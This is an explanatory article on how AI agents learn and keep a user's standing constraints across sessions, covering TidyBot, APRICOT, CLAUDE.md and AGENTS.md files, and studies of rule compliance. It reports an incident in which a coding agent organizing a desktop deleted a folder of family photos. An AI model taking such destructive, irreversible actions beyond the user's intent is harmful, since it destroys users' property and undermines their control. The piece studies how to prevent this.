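# How AI agents learn one user's standing constraints across sessions

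## What a standing constraint is and what learning one involves

A standing constraint is a limit or requirement that a user sets on how an AI agent works. The user expects the agent to follow it in every later task it applies to, until the user changes or withdraws it. Examples include "Show me emails before you send them" and "Keep client names out of file names." An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as reading and deleting files, sending messages or buying things. It carries out a request by choosing one such action after another. Users who give an agent recurring work will want it to follow their constraints without being reminded each time.

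An invented example shows why learning a standing constraint is hard. A user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop. The agent deletes some old installers, temporary files and one blurred photo from a beach holiday. "You shouldn't have deleted that photo," the user writes. The user mentions only one file, which is already gone, but expects the agent to apply the objection to some of the files it handles in later sessions, without having said which.

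### Constraints and their neighbours

Researchers have several names for similar ideas. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a study of instructions that go missing when software summarizes a long conversation, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a "side constraint" as a requirement or preference that governs how a system carries out a task and still applies to later relevant actions in the same session. Their test is whether removing the constraint would change which actions are acceptable but leave the task's goal the same. In their example, a user wants an agent to tell Sarah by email that the user will be late, "but show me the draft before sending anything from now on". The goal is to inform Sarah, and the requirement to show drafts still applies after that email is sent. Unlike a standing constraint, which must carry over to later sessions, a side constraint lapses by the end of the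 session.

The "standing rule" in *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a standing constraint. It is a stable preference or constraint that determines the right action in some future task. In the paper's example, a user avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions this, and later finds that the agent has accepted an invitation to a crowded event.

Three other things look like standing constraints but need different handling. A one-off instruction, such as "Leave the photo folder alone today, I'm halfway through sorting it," ends with its task. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an oat-milk order that a user limits to a single delivery. The agent should record the exact quantity for that delivery and not apply it to the next one.

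A fact about the user differs from a standing constraint because it does not direct the agent to do anything. For example, deleting the holiday photos is more serious if they exist only on this laptop, but that fact is not an instruction. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) explains that an agent reasons over a fact as evidence but applies a preference as a standing instruction. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory in agents, labels "no coffee after 2pm" as a rule that users set for themselves and keeps it separate from "from now on you should" instructions to the agent. This division is sound, but an agent that orders the user's coffee should treat the coffee rule as an instruction too.

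Matters of taste are the hardest to separate from standing constraints. Wang and colleagues put choices among acceptable answers in a separate category. For example, a user who likes albums sorted by place will be only mildly annoyed to find them sorted by date. But if the same user says "always sort by place", the preference becomes a requirement. The two differ in strength, which is part of any constraint.

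### The parts of a constraint

Suppose the user of the laptop spells the rule out: "Don't permanently delete my personal photos without asking me, apart from exact duplicates, until I've set up a backup." The rule requires the agent to ask before a permanent deletion. Its scope, meaning the tasks, places and conditions in which it applies, is personal photos anywhere on the laptop, with an exception for exact duplicates. It lasts until a backup exists. Only the wording indicates the rule's strength, since a flat "don't" means the agent may not decide for itself that saving a few megabytes of disk space justifies deleting a photo.

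*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extracts much the same items from a user's feedback: the requested behaviour, its scope, its conditions and its exceptions. Scope has more dimensions than the photo rule suggests. Ding and colleagues ask which user, task, tool, time window or group a stored item may be used for. On a family laptop, one person's rule about photos may not apply to another person's requests.

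Legal philosophy has the clearest account of how strongly a rule binds. *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning* (Greenawalt, 1997) explains Frederick Schauer's distinction between rules of thumb and mandatory rules. A rule of thumb gives way when the reason behind it does not apply, whereas a mandatory rule still carries weight, though very strong reasons can override it. Mandatory rules differ in how much weight they carry. If a user's rule is "Ask before deleting" and a photo shows only the inside of a pocket, an agent that treats the rule as a rule of thumb deletes the photo because nobody could want it, while an agent that treats the rule as mandatory still asks. *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) offers a reason to prefer the mandatory reading, which is that rules settle who has the power to decide. By setting this rule, the user has taken back the decision, even in cases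 where the agent's judgement would have been fine.

An agent also needs to record the period during which a constraint holds. Lu and colleagues give every stored claim about a user a status: active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted by the user.

### Why each session starts blank

A session is one continuous interaction with an agent. During it, the agent works from its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic, the window in a coding agent such as Claude Code holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has read and its own responses. Each new session starts with a fresh window.

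An agent starts each session blank because ordinary use does not change a language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the models as functions without memory, so anything that should carry over from one call to the next has to appear in the new prompt. Within a session, the surrounding software supplies the conversation so far, which is why the agent seems to remember what the user typed ten minutes ago. Unless that text is also carried into the next session, the agent will no longer have the user's objection about the photo. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) identifies having to restate such requirements as the main source of friction for returning users.

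In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) suggests asking where a given chatbot product keeps information and how it reuses it. Lin rejects both the common belief that a chatbot learns from everything users tell it and the opposing belief that it can retain nothing. Products keep information in three main places.

One place to store a constraint is the model's weights. A developer can train a preference into them, but that takes a separate training run, and the user cannot open the weights afterwards to read or correct the rule. The other two places are outside the model, and engineers call them persistent memory. One is a file that the software loads into the context window at the start of every session. The agent always has its contents available, but they take up space in the window, so the file has to stay fairly short. The other is a larger store that the agent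 searches on demand, retrieving the records that seem relevant to the current request and adding them to the context. This store can hold years of notes, but the search can miss relevant ones. The request "Free up some space" shares no words with the note "user was upset about a beach picture", so a search based on similar wording may not find that note even when it is the one that matters.

### Four kinds of evidence

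Before an agent can store a constraint it needs some sign that the user has one. The signs come in four kinds.

Users can give examples. The owner of the laptop might mark a dozen files "keep" or "delete", and the agent looks for the pattern. The user doesn't have to put the boundary into words, but examples show it only for the kinds of cases they cover, so twelve decisions about photos reveal little about tax returns.

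Users can also state the rule. This is the most direct evidence, but people state rules with ordinary cases in mind. A user who says "Never delete photos" probably doesn't mean the thousands of thumbnail images that a web browser stores. Wu and colleagues point out that many rules stay unspoken unless the agent asks, and the user's answers to such questions count as statements too.

A correction ties the constraint to a real action and shows that the user cared enough to object. But it comes only after a mistake has done harm, and the user usually describes the specific case instead of the general rule.

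Finally, the agent can watch what the user does. If the user copies every photo to an external drive before clearing a folder, the habit suggests an unstated constraint, but it might equally reflect an old camera that needs the copies. Lu and colleagues therefore store each claim with its evidence, so that the agent can distinguish a disposition the user has explicitly stated several times from one inferred from a single choice. They note that a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste.

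### From one objection to a working rule

Whatever the evidence, a system has to notice it, generalize from it to a rule, set the rule's scope, and then store, apply and revise the rule.

To learn a standing constraint, an agent must first notice which messages express one. A program that looks for words like "always" or "never" would miss "You shouldn't have deleted that photo". Most of what users type is about the task at hand and should not be stored. Zhou and colleagues' system examines each message for a correction that might be reusable and discards instructions that belong to one task only.

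To generalize is to find candidate rules that would explain the objection. At least four fit, each broader than the one before:

| Candidate rule | Harm it fails to prevent | Trouble it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete this photo | The agent deletes the next picture from the same trip | Almost none |
| Never delete anything in the photo folder without asking | The agent deletes photos that the user left on the desktop | A question for each of forty identical shots |
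| Never delete any file without asking | The agent saves a tiny cropped copy over an original | A question for every temporary file |
| Never take any irreversible action without asking | The agent wrongly assumes that a backup exists | A question before every email it sends |

(The ladder is a strict one only if "delete" means delete for good. Moving a file to the trash breaks the third rule as worded and leaves the fourth intact.)

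A broad prohibition implies the narrower ones inside it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses this structure for agents that stay present after finishing a job. A user who forbids any continued presence also forbids unprompted activity and expansion into new applications. A narrow prohibition does not imply a broader one, but an agent that has only one objection to learn from has to reason from narrow to broad.

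A little probability makes the problem exact. Lu and colleagues describe memory as a belief about the user that every observation updates, and offer this as a guide to design, since their system does not calculate the probabilities. For the four rules, the update is

P(rule | objection) ∝ P(objection | rule) × P(rule).

All four rules forbid deleting the beach photo, so all four predict the objection about equally well. The middle term is then roughly the same for each, and the objection doesn't change how the agent ranks the rules. What the agent does next depends mostly on its prior assumptions about what people tend to mean. Other evidence can separate the rules. The user asked for more disk space and did not mind losing the installers, which counts against a rule covering all deletions.

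Landymore reports in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* that Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* notes that he had also asked it to delete temporary Office files, so a ban on all deletions would have ruled out part of the job. Davidov publicly drew two lessons, one broader than the other: keep the agent out of the file system altogether, and "don't let it touch anything that is hard to repair". The deletion looked permanent because the photos were not in the trash and apparently not in iCloud, but Apple's support staff pointed him to a way to restore an earlier backup. An agent can follow a rule about irreversible actions only as well as it knows which actions someone can undo.

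Setting the scope means choosing among such candidates and adding conditions and exceptions. Schauer's stock example is a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule. If the purpose is to prevent disturbance, the rule covers too much, because it shuts out guide dogs, and too little, because it admits other unruly animals. Any rule based on only one feature of a case can cover too much or too little. The restaurant owner at least knows the rule's purpose, whereas the agent has to guess both the purpose and the rule from one incident.

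The two errors do different amounts of harm. If the agent settles on "this photo", it will delete the next one and repeat the loss. If it settles on "all irreversible actions", it will interrupt the user all day or refuse ordinary work. Suppose that losing a wanted photo is as bad for this user as 200 needless questions. A question is then worth asking whenever the chance that the user wants the photo exceeds one in 200. By the same reasoning, the agent can delete an installer without asking if anyone can download it again in a minute. Wu and colleagues express the general trade-off as the expected benefit in future tasks minus the burden of the interaction. By that measure, the best time to ask is often right after the correction, when "Should I check with you before deleting any photo?" could replace hundreds of later interruptions.

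An agent could judge each file on its merits instead of following a fixed rule. Schauer argues that such discretion reduces the errors that occur when a rule fits its purpose badly, but adds mistakes by whoever exercises the judgement. If an agent using its own judgement deletes a photo the user treasured, the user has some reason to prefer a fixed rule, even a clumsy one.

The agent must then store the constraint. Ding and colleagues want a check between writing a record and letting it influence behaviour, and they hold that the scope of a stored item should never silently widen. The sensible reading is that the agent may propose a broader rule if the user can see it and object, since a ban on all widening would confine the agent to the one photo. Widening is also far riskier for permissions than for prohibitions, because a user who once approved a deletion has not agreed to all later ones.

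After storing a constraint, an agent still has to apply it. The record has to be in the context window when the agent is about to delete something, and the agent then has to follow it. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that retrieve a preference at the start of a task, or even repeat it in their plan, but violate it by the end. An agent complies only if its action respects the constraint, so reciting the rule correctly is not evidence of compliance.

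A constraint needs revising when the user's circumstances or wishes change. Lu and colleagues object to systems that overwrite old entries, because this erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has withdrawn. Zhou and colleagues let their system remove a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. This policy is cautious and probably right for photos, but users seldom say when a rule no longer applies. The laptop's owner may set up a backup in March without telling the agent, and in June the agent will still be asking about every blurred photo.

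## TidyBot: a robot that turns a few placements into general rules

TidyBot is a wheeled robot with one arm that picks objects up off the floor and puts them where a particular person wants them. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) introduced the robot's method, which several later projects have borrowed or used as a baseline. The user gives a few example placements, a language model summarizes them as a general rule, and the robot applies the rule to objects it has not handled before. The system learns the user's preferences only from these examples, so it depends heavily on how well it generalizes from them.

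### Earlier ways of learning where things go

The right place for a shirt varies by person and could be a drawer, a shelf or a closet. Classical tidying systems required the user to point to a destination for each object or specify a target layout for the room. This left little room for misunderstanding, but the user had to give new instructions for every new object.

Other researchers had robots learn where things usually go by averaging over many people. This requires no effort from the user, and before the robot knows anything about that user, it has a population default, a behaviour that suits most people. However, this approach fails anyone with unusual habits.

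A more personal approach predicts one person's choices from those of similar people. Abdo and colleagues did this in 2015 with collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations. If people who shelve tea next to coffee also tend to keep sugar there, the robot can guess where a new tea-and-coffee person wants the sugar. In 2022 Kapelyukh and Johns built NeatNet, which represents each person's tidying style as a short list of numbers. Both methods need a large collection of other people's choices, which takes a lot of work to gather. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) gave both methods a more varied test, using arrangements by 72 real people, and each method put only 28% of objects where the person had. NeatNet had little training data for each piece of furniture, which partly explains its score.

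Wu, Antonova and colleagues wanted to learn personal rules without the data collection. They reasoned that a language model already contains a great deal of general knowledge about household objects and how people group them, so a handful of examples might be enough to show which grouping a particular user has in mind.

### From four garments to one rule

The user types in a few placements. In the paper's example, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet.

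The software rewrites these examples as a short piece of code that lists the objects, then the "receptacles" (the drawer and the closet), then one pick-and-place command for each example. The last line begins a comment summarizing the code, and the language model completes it. Code suits this task because language models are trained on a great deal of it and other software can easily read the result. The model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and it needed no extra training. For the four garments, it generated "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet."

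A second prompt contains this summary, a list of new objects and the same two receptacles. The model fills in a command for each new object. Black socks and navy socks go to the closet, and a white shirt and a beige shirt go to the drawer.

The summary also helps the robot recognize what is on the floor. The language model extracts the summary's categories, here light-coloured and dark-coloured clothing, and passes them to CLIP, an image classifier that matches a picture to the best-fitting phrase on a list. CLIP then has to choose between two categories instead of among every garment the user might own. On 222 close-up photos from the robot's trials, CLIP was right 95.5% of the time when given the summary's categories, 70.7% when given the names of all the objects in the scene, and 52.3% when given the names of all the objects in every scene.

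The same procedure teaches the robot how to handle objects. The model uses a separate set of examples to write a rule such as "Pick and place shirts, pick and toss socks." The robot then repeats a loop until an overhead camera finds nothing more on the floor. The camera finds the nearest object, the robot drives to it and takes a close-up, CLIP chooses the category, and the two rules determine the receptacle and whether to place the object or toss it.

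### A second rule that fits the same examples

The light-and-dark rule fits all four placements, but so does a rule that puts socks and yellow shirts in the drawer and other shirts in the closet. The two rules give different placements for every new garment.

| New object | Light clothes in drawer, dark clothes in closet | Socks and yellow shirts in drawer, other shirts in closet |
|---|---|---|
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer |
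| White shirt | Drawer | Closet |
| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer |
| Beige shirt | Drawer | Closet |

If the user meant the second rule, TidyBot would put all four new garments in the wrong place. As with the objection to the deleted photo, the examples fit the rival rules equally well, so the choice depends on which rule seemed more likely beforehand.

The light-and-dark rule is arguably more likely, since it is shorter and doesn't have to treat yellow separately. But the yellow shirt might be the one the user sleeps in, which a model can't tell from the word "yellow". *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind how people arrange objects: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence (keeping related things together) and commonsense appropriateness. A language model can judge the last two fairly well from the names of objects, but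 it can infer much less about habit from them.

One more example, showing where the user puts black socks, would rule out one of the two rules. If the socks go in the drawer, the light-and-dark rule is wrong, and if they go in the closet, the socks rule is wrong.

In the paper's illustrations, when the language model has the four examples but does not write a summary, it sends both pairs of socks to the drawer and the beige shirt to the closet, as the socks rule would. It gives the same answers when it has no examples and relies on common sense. In this case, the user's examples seem to have made no difference until the model had to state a rule.

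### The benchmark

To test the method on more than four garments, Wu, Antonova and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles. For each receptacle, the system gets two example placements and must predict two more, for a total of 672 examples and 672 unseen placements. Accuracy is the share of objects that go to the correct receptacle, averaged over the scenarios.

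On unseen objects, the summary method was right 91.2% of the time. The same model scored 78.5% when given the examples without a summary, so writing the rule down first removed more than half of the errors. Using only common sense, it scored 45.6%. Its placements were sensible but often not the ones this user wanted, which suggests that defaults based on what most people prefer work poorly when preferences vary this much.

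The paper also tested simpler methods of generalizing that put each new object with the most similar example. Measuring similarity with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of how concepts relate, scored 67.5%. Comparing numerical representations of the objects' names did better, scoring 77.8% with the language model RoBERTa and 83.7% with CLIP.

The scenarios involve different kinds of sorting, and some involve several at once:

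| Basis for sorting | Example | Scenarios | Examples, no summary | CLIP similarity | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Clothes here, toys there | 86 | 80.1% | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Attribute | Plastic here, metal there | 27 | 72.7% | 79.8% | 85.6% |
| Function | Winter clothes here, summer clothes there | 24 | 75.7% | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Subcategory | Shirts on the sofa, other clothes in the closet | 31 | 77.0% | 84.7% | 90.1% |
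| Multiple categories | Books and toys on the same shelf | 17 | 81.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |

The summary helped most with function, raising the score by 18 points over examples alone. It did worst on attributes. One possible reason, suggested by the shirts and socks, is that two examples per receptacle are not enough to distinguish a rule about colour from a more obvious one about types of clothing.

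When a person wrote the summary and the language model only applied it, accuracy rose to 97.5%. So the model could follow a good rule nearly all the time, and about six of the nine percentage points it lost with its own summaries came from writing a worse rule than a person would. The most common fault was a summary that only listed the example objects, which doesn't help the model place a new one. Other summaries merged two receptacles, turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers". Older models listed the example objects more often, and text-davinci-002 scored only 75.7% on unseen objects. Google's PaLM 540B scored the same, although it was slightly better than text-davinci-003 at common-sense placement.

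The summary method scored 91.8% on the objects in the examples themselves, a less prominent result that matters more for standing constraints. It misplaced about one in twelve of the objects whose place the user had just specified, because the second prompt contains the summary and not the examples. An agent can avoid this by keeping the examples and checking them before it applies the general rule. It could also use them to reconsider the rule when a new placement doesn't fit.

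### Human judges and a real room

Benchmark answers depend on the judgement of the people who wrote them, so Wu, Antonova and colleagues asked 40 people from their own institutions to judge the results. Each participant saw 24 scenarios, each with the example placements and the predictions from the summary method and from CLIP similarity. Across 960 judgements, participants preferred the summary method in 46.9% and CLIP in 19.1%, and rated them equal in the rest. The gap was widest for sorting by function (60.0% to 11.2%), where CLIP tended to sort by type of object instead and might, for example, put dress pants with sweatpants.

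The participants, like the robot, had to infer somebody else's preferences from a few examples. Their agreement shows that the summaries match what most people would conclude, but it can't show that the conclusion is right for the user who placed the yellow shirt.

The physical trials used eight room set-ups, each with ten new objects, and the robot tidied each one three times. It put away 85.0% of the 240 objects correctly. The overhead camera failed to locate 18 of them, CLIP gave about ten the wrong category, and the robot fumbled roughly eight more. Given the category, the language model chose the right receptacle and the right way of handling the object every time. All of the failures came from perception or movement, even though the ceiling cameras and receptacle positions known in advance made both easier.

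Without such help, robots in 2026 still struggle to tidy a room. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in simulated homes where they had to explore, work out what needed doing and do it. The best system on the tidying scenario, a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 20.7% of the possible progress after ten rounds of improving its own control tools. Choosing the right object was much easier than moving it. In a separate test, where a robot only had to touch the object that suited a user's preference or a sorting rule, an agent running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 80% of the time. Mao and colleagues report that the planning software often gave appropriate instructions, but the robots then got stuck retrying a single step.

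### Consistent users and cheap mistakes

TidyBot's users are easier to learn from than real ones. Each scenario follows a consistent rule, and *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) points out that each object has a single correct place. The robot receives all the examples at the start, and the user never corrects it or changes a preference.

Ramachandruni and Chernova had each of their 72 participants arrange six sets of objects in the same fridge, pantry, cabinet, dresser or display shelf. When they compared fridges arranged by people with fridges arranged by rules like TidyBot's, the people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next. In one of their examples, a person puts a jar of peanut butter on different shelves at different times but wants it near the bread, a preference that a rule naming one shelf can't capture.

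On this data, a version of TidyBot put 44% of objects where the person had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TidyBot, because its method takes a single example arrangement and the researchers picked one of the five at random. Their own system, ContextSortLM, reached 59%. It writes rules for all five arrangements, merges them into a record that allows an object several acceptable places, and takes account of what is already on the shelves. A score of 100% may be out of reach for any system, since the measure counts only the shelf the person used on that occasion as correct. Rankings by 108 online raters showed few significant differences between the systems' arrangements, which suggests that people tolerate a fair amount of variation in where their groceries go.

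That tolerance is the main reason to be careful about extending TidyBot's results to other constraints. Misplacing one object in eleven is a good result for laundry, because the user can find and move a misplaced shirt in a few seconds. The same error rate would be intolerable if the rule were to keep medicines on the top shelf, out of a toddler's reach, yet the benchmark would count a misplaced medicine the same as a misplaced sock. Nothing in TidyBot's procedure makes it more careful when a mistake would be more serious.

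TidyBot also can't leave an object alone, because it has to put away everything it finds. Many standing constraints require leaving things alone, such as a request not to touch the papers on the desk. Collin and Ayub (2026) added this option in APOLLO, the system they present in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*. APOLLO trains a small model on one user's past arrangements. For each object, the model assigns a probability to every surface and to "unplaced". If the two highest probabilities are too close, APOLLO passes the object to a large language model.

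APOLLO scored 61% on the arrangements by real people, slightly ahead of ContextSortLM. On a harder set of computer-generated rooms, the systems that were better at placing objects were worse at recognizing which ones to leave alone. ContextSortLM found the right surface for 30% of the objects that belonged somewhere, but recognized only 22% of those it should have left alone. APOLLO's small model on its own placed 17% correctly and recognized 56% of those to leave alone. The full system managed 25% and 47%, so a user with a do-not-touch rule would still see the robot break it about half the time. Consulting a language model adds information about what people usually do with a yellow shirt, but not about why this user put it in the drawer.

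### Robots that ask

The user does know, and the robot could ask. TidyBot never does, a limitation that *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) notes when it uses the system as a baseline. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, built a robot for stocking fridges that treats ambiguous examples as the central problem. From two demonstrations, a language model proposes five different preferences that would all explain what the user did. It then drafts yes-or-no questions about the differences between them, and the robot asks the one expected to reduce its uncertainty the most:

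gain(question) = H(preferences) − expected H(preferences | answer).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the two rules for shirts and socks are equally likely, H is one bit. Asking "Do black socks go in the closet?" gains one bit, because either answer eliminates one rule. Asking "Do white socks go in the drawer?" gains zero bits, because the answer is yes under both rules.

The robot stops asking once it has a plan that would do nearly as well as any other under the preferences the user might still have. If the floor held only white socks and a black shirt, both rules would lead to the same placements, so the robot would not need to ask. This is sensible for one task, but an agent that learns for later sessions has some reason to ask anyway, because it will eventually find black socks, which the two rules would place differently.

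In 100 test cases, APRICOT identified the user's preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. Summarizing the demonstrations without asking questions, as TidyBot does, identified it 35% of the time. These figures are much lower than TidyBot's 91.2% partly because this test counts a preference as correct only if the resulting plan fully satisfies the user's true preference. Letting a language model run the questioning by itself achieved 39% accuracy and took more than three times as many questions as APRICOT. A language model played the user throughout, so the answers were probably more patient and consistent than a person's. APRICOT assumes that one of its five candidate preferences is right. If the user sleeps in the yellow shirt and no candidate allows for that, questions that only compare the candidates may never reveal this.

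Two studies tested how people respond when a system asks them questions. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) asks about a vague request such as "tidy the desk up" and then shows the user a picture of the planned result. Participants rated how well the picture matched their intention at 2.90 out of 5, against 1.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 working without questions. The study had only six participants, and no robot moved anything. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses smart glasses to let a robot see what the user is handling and ask about it at that moment, for example whose mug this is. The robot stores the answers for later tasks. Eleven of 18 participants preferred this to answering questions after the task or teaching the robot unprompted. Having the robot ask made it easier to tell what information it still needed, but total workload did not differ significantly, and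 some participants found that the questions interrupted them.

Asking also stops working once the robot treats the question as settled. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated household agent on 40 simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. The agent checked its stored notes before each task and asked a question if they left the request ambiguous. Before the change, an agent that could only ask succeeded on 54.1% of new tasks, compared with 32.3% for an agent with no memory. After the change, the agent that could only ask fell to 35.7%, while the agent with no memory scored 44.8%. The asking agent's notes were out of date but still seemed to answer the question, so it rarely asked. An agent that could also learn from corrections after a mistake scored 70.5% before the change and 68.8% after it.

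## CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md: rules and notes kept in files

TidyBot had to work out a user's rule from a few examples. A coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code in a project folder, usually gets the rule in words, from an instruction file that the user writes and the software loads each session. This removes much of the guesswork about what the rule is, but someone still has to decide whom it covers and delete it when it no longer holds. Following the rule every time is also harder for the agent than reading it.

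### What the user writes and what the agent notes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses instructions that the user writes in files named CLAUDE.md. It also keeps its own files of notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, based on the user's corrections and preferences and what it learns about the project. Anthropic suggests adding a line to CLAUDE.md when the agent makes the same mistake twice, or when the user repeats a correction from the last session.

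Where a rule is stored determines its scope:

| Location | Whose work it affects | When Claude Code loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Organization's CLAUDE.md, in a system folder | Everyone using the organization's machines | Start of each session |
| CLAUDE.md in the user's home folder | One person, in all projects | Start of each session |
| CLAUDE.md in the project folder | Everyone on the project | Start of each session |
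| CLAUDE.local.md in the project folder | One person, in one project | Start of each session |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | Everyone on the project, in that subfolder | When the agent first reads or edits another file there |
| Rule file with a path pattern | Work on files whose names match | When the agent opens a matching file |
| Auto memory | One project on one computer | First 200 lines or 25KB of an index at the start, other notes when needed |

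Claude Code loads all the applicable files into the context window, from broadest to narrowest. No file overrides another, whereas in most software a narrow setting overrides a broad one. If a user's rule conflicts with the project's, the agent may follow either.

Loading a subfolder's file only when the agent works there saves space, but some rules can then load too late. If a user puts "Don't open anything in this folder" in the folder's own CLAUDE.md, the agent will see the rule only after opening something.

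Auto memory can apply a rule to fewer projects than the user intended. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "always use pnpm, not npm" (two programs that install JavaScript packages), and Claude Code saves this to auto memory, which belongs to one project on one computer. A user who meant every project will have to repeat the rule in the next one, or ask the agent to put it in the CLAUDE.md in the home folder. The agent also decides what is worth noting, so it may not record a correction. The notes are plain text, and the user can open, edit or delete them.

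AGENTS.md does the same job as CLAUDE.md in a format that many agents share. OpenAI's Codex reads one AGENTS.md from the user's own settings folder and another from the project. By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md there. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that Codex also maintains its own memory across sessions. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT normally keeps its memory with the user's account instead of in a project's files, so a saved preference carries over from one subject to another.

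### Guidance and enforcement

Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code sends the contents of CLAUDE.md to the model as a message, and the model tries to follow them but may not. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a user needs a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as just before the agent uses a tool. An organization can also forbid particular commands or file paths in its settings.

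The rule from the laptop example, "Don't permanently delete my personal photos without asking me," works in CLAUDE.md only if the model applies it when choosing a command. The model can, however, recognize that a scanned snapshot with a meaningless file name is a personal photo. A hook that blocks every command to delete an image file works even if the model fails to apply the rule. But it also stops the agent from deleting old icons, and it may miss a deletion inside a script the agent wrote.

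A hook can therefore enforce only rules that can be checked mechanically. "Never push code to the main branch" is easy to check, but "don't make big changes without talking to me first" depends on what counts as big. For a serious and irreversible harm, it makes sense to use both a crude hook to prevent the worst outcome and a written rule for cases that need judgement.

One advantage of writing a rule in the project's main CLAUDE.md, rather than in the conversation, is that Claude Code rereads the file after compaction. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary, which may leave out an instruction given only in chat.

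### One person's habit in everyone's file

A project's CLAUDE.md is usually stored with its code. When one developer saves a change to the file in the shared project, colleagues receive the new instructions with the code, and their agents follow them from the next session. This is useful for rules the team has agreed on, such as how to name files, but it also spreads rules the team never agreed on.

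Suppose the project's full set of tests takes twenty minutes on Priya's slow laptop. She tells her agent, "Add this to CLAUDE.md: don't run all the tests without asking me." The agent adds the line to the project's file, which she shares along with her other changes. The next day, her colleagues' agents also stop to ask before running the tests, which take only two minutes on their computers. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so it skips the tests and passes on a bug. A colleague who opens the file can't tell that "me" is Priya or that the reason for the rule is her laptop.

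Anthropic advises teams to keep personal preferences out of the project file. If Priya put her rule in the CLAUDE.md in her home folder, it would also restrict testing in her small projects. CLAUDE.local.md has about the right scope, but auto memory fits even better, because her rule is about one computer and should not apply on a faster one.

If Priya's team keeps its rules in AGENTS.md, adding a CLAUDE.local.md file makes Claude Code stop reading them in her sessions by default, because it counts CLAUDE.local.md as a CLAUDE.md file. Adding one private line about tests would drop all of the team's rules unless she also changed a setting. Her colleagues would notice only when her agent's work stopped matching theirs.

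### What task success leaves out

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, tested whether instruction files help agents complete programming tasks. The 138 tasks were bug fixes and new features from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. Four agents attempted them: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open-weight model. Each agent worked under three conditions: with no instruction file, with one generated by its own software, and with the developers' file. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

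The developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average (p = 0.21), and generated files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant. The paper's summary gives a cost increase of over 20%, which fits the generated files, since they added 23% on these tasks and 20% on a second set. The developers' files added about 19% when the reported costs for the four agents are averaged, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to 42% for GPT-5.2.

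Agents did follow the instruction files, so poor compliance does not explain the lack of improvement. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Agents also ran more tests and read more of the project when they had instruction files. Many of the instruction files included an overview of the code, but this did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

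The success rate is the wrong measure of whether an agent follows standing constraints. Gloaguen and colleagues designed their new tests to accept any code that solved the task, which is a fair way to measure ability but doesn't check how the agent did the work. If a project's rule is "Ask before adding a new software package," an agent that adds one without asking can pass every test, while one that stops to ask may submit nothing and fail. The developers' files may have worked as intended, and some of the extra cost may have come from testing the developers had requested.

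The figures on tool use come closer to measuring compliance, but they mostly show that agents do more of what a file recommends. They can't show how often an agent does something a file forbids.

### Following the rule every time

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured compliance with a single rule. The instruction file told Claude Code to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Agents never wrote this comment without the rule, so each appearance was a response to the instruction. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions, most with the model Sonnet 4.6.

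In the standard set-up, the agent included the comment in only 67.7% of functions, even though the rule was in its context window and hard to misunderstand.

Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. Across the main set of sessions, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. If an agent starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, ten more functions bring the odds to

4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.2,

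which is a compliance rate of about 69%. The average hides large differences between tasks. When the agent built a login system, there was no steady decline. When it built an analytics page, the odds fell by about 17% per function, and compliance in one type of file dropped from 98% among the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth.

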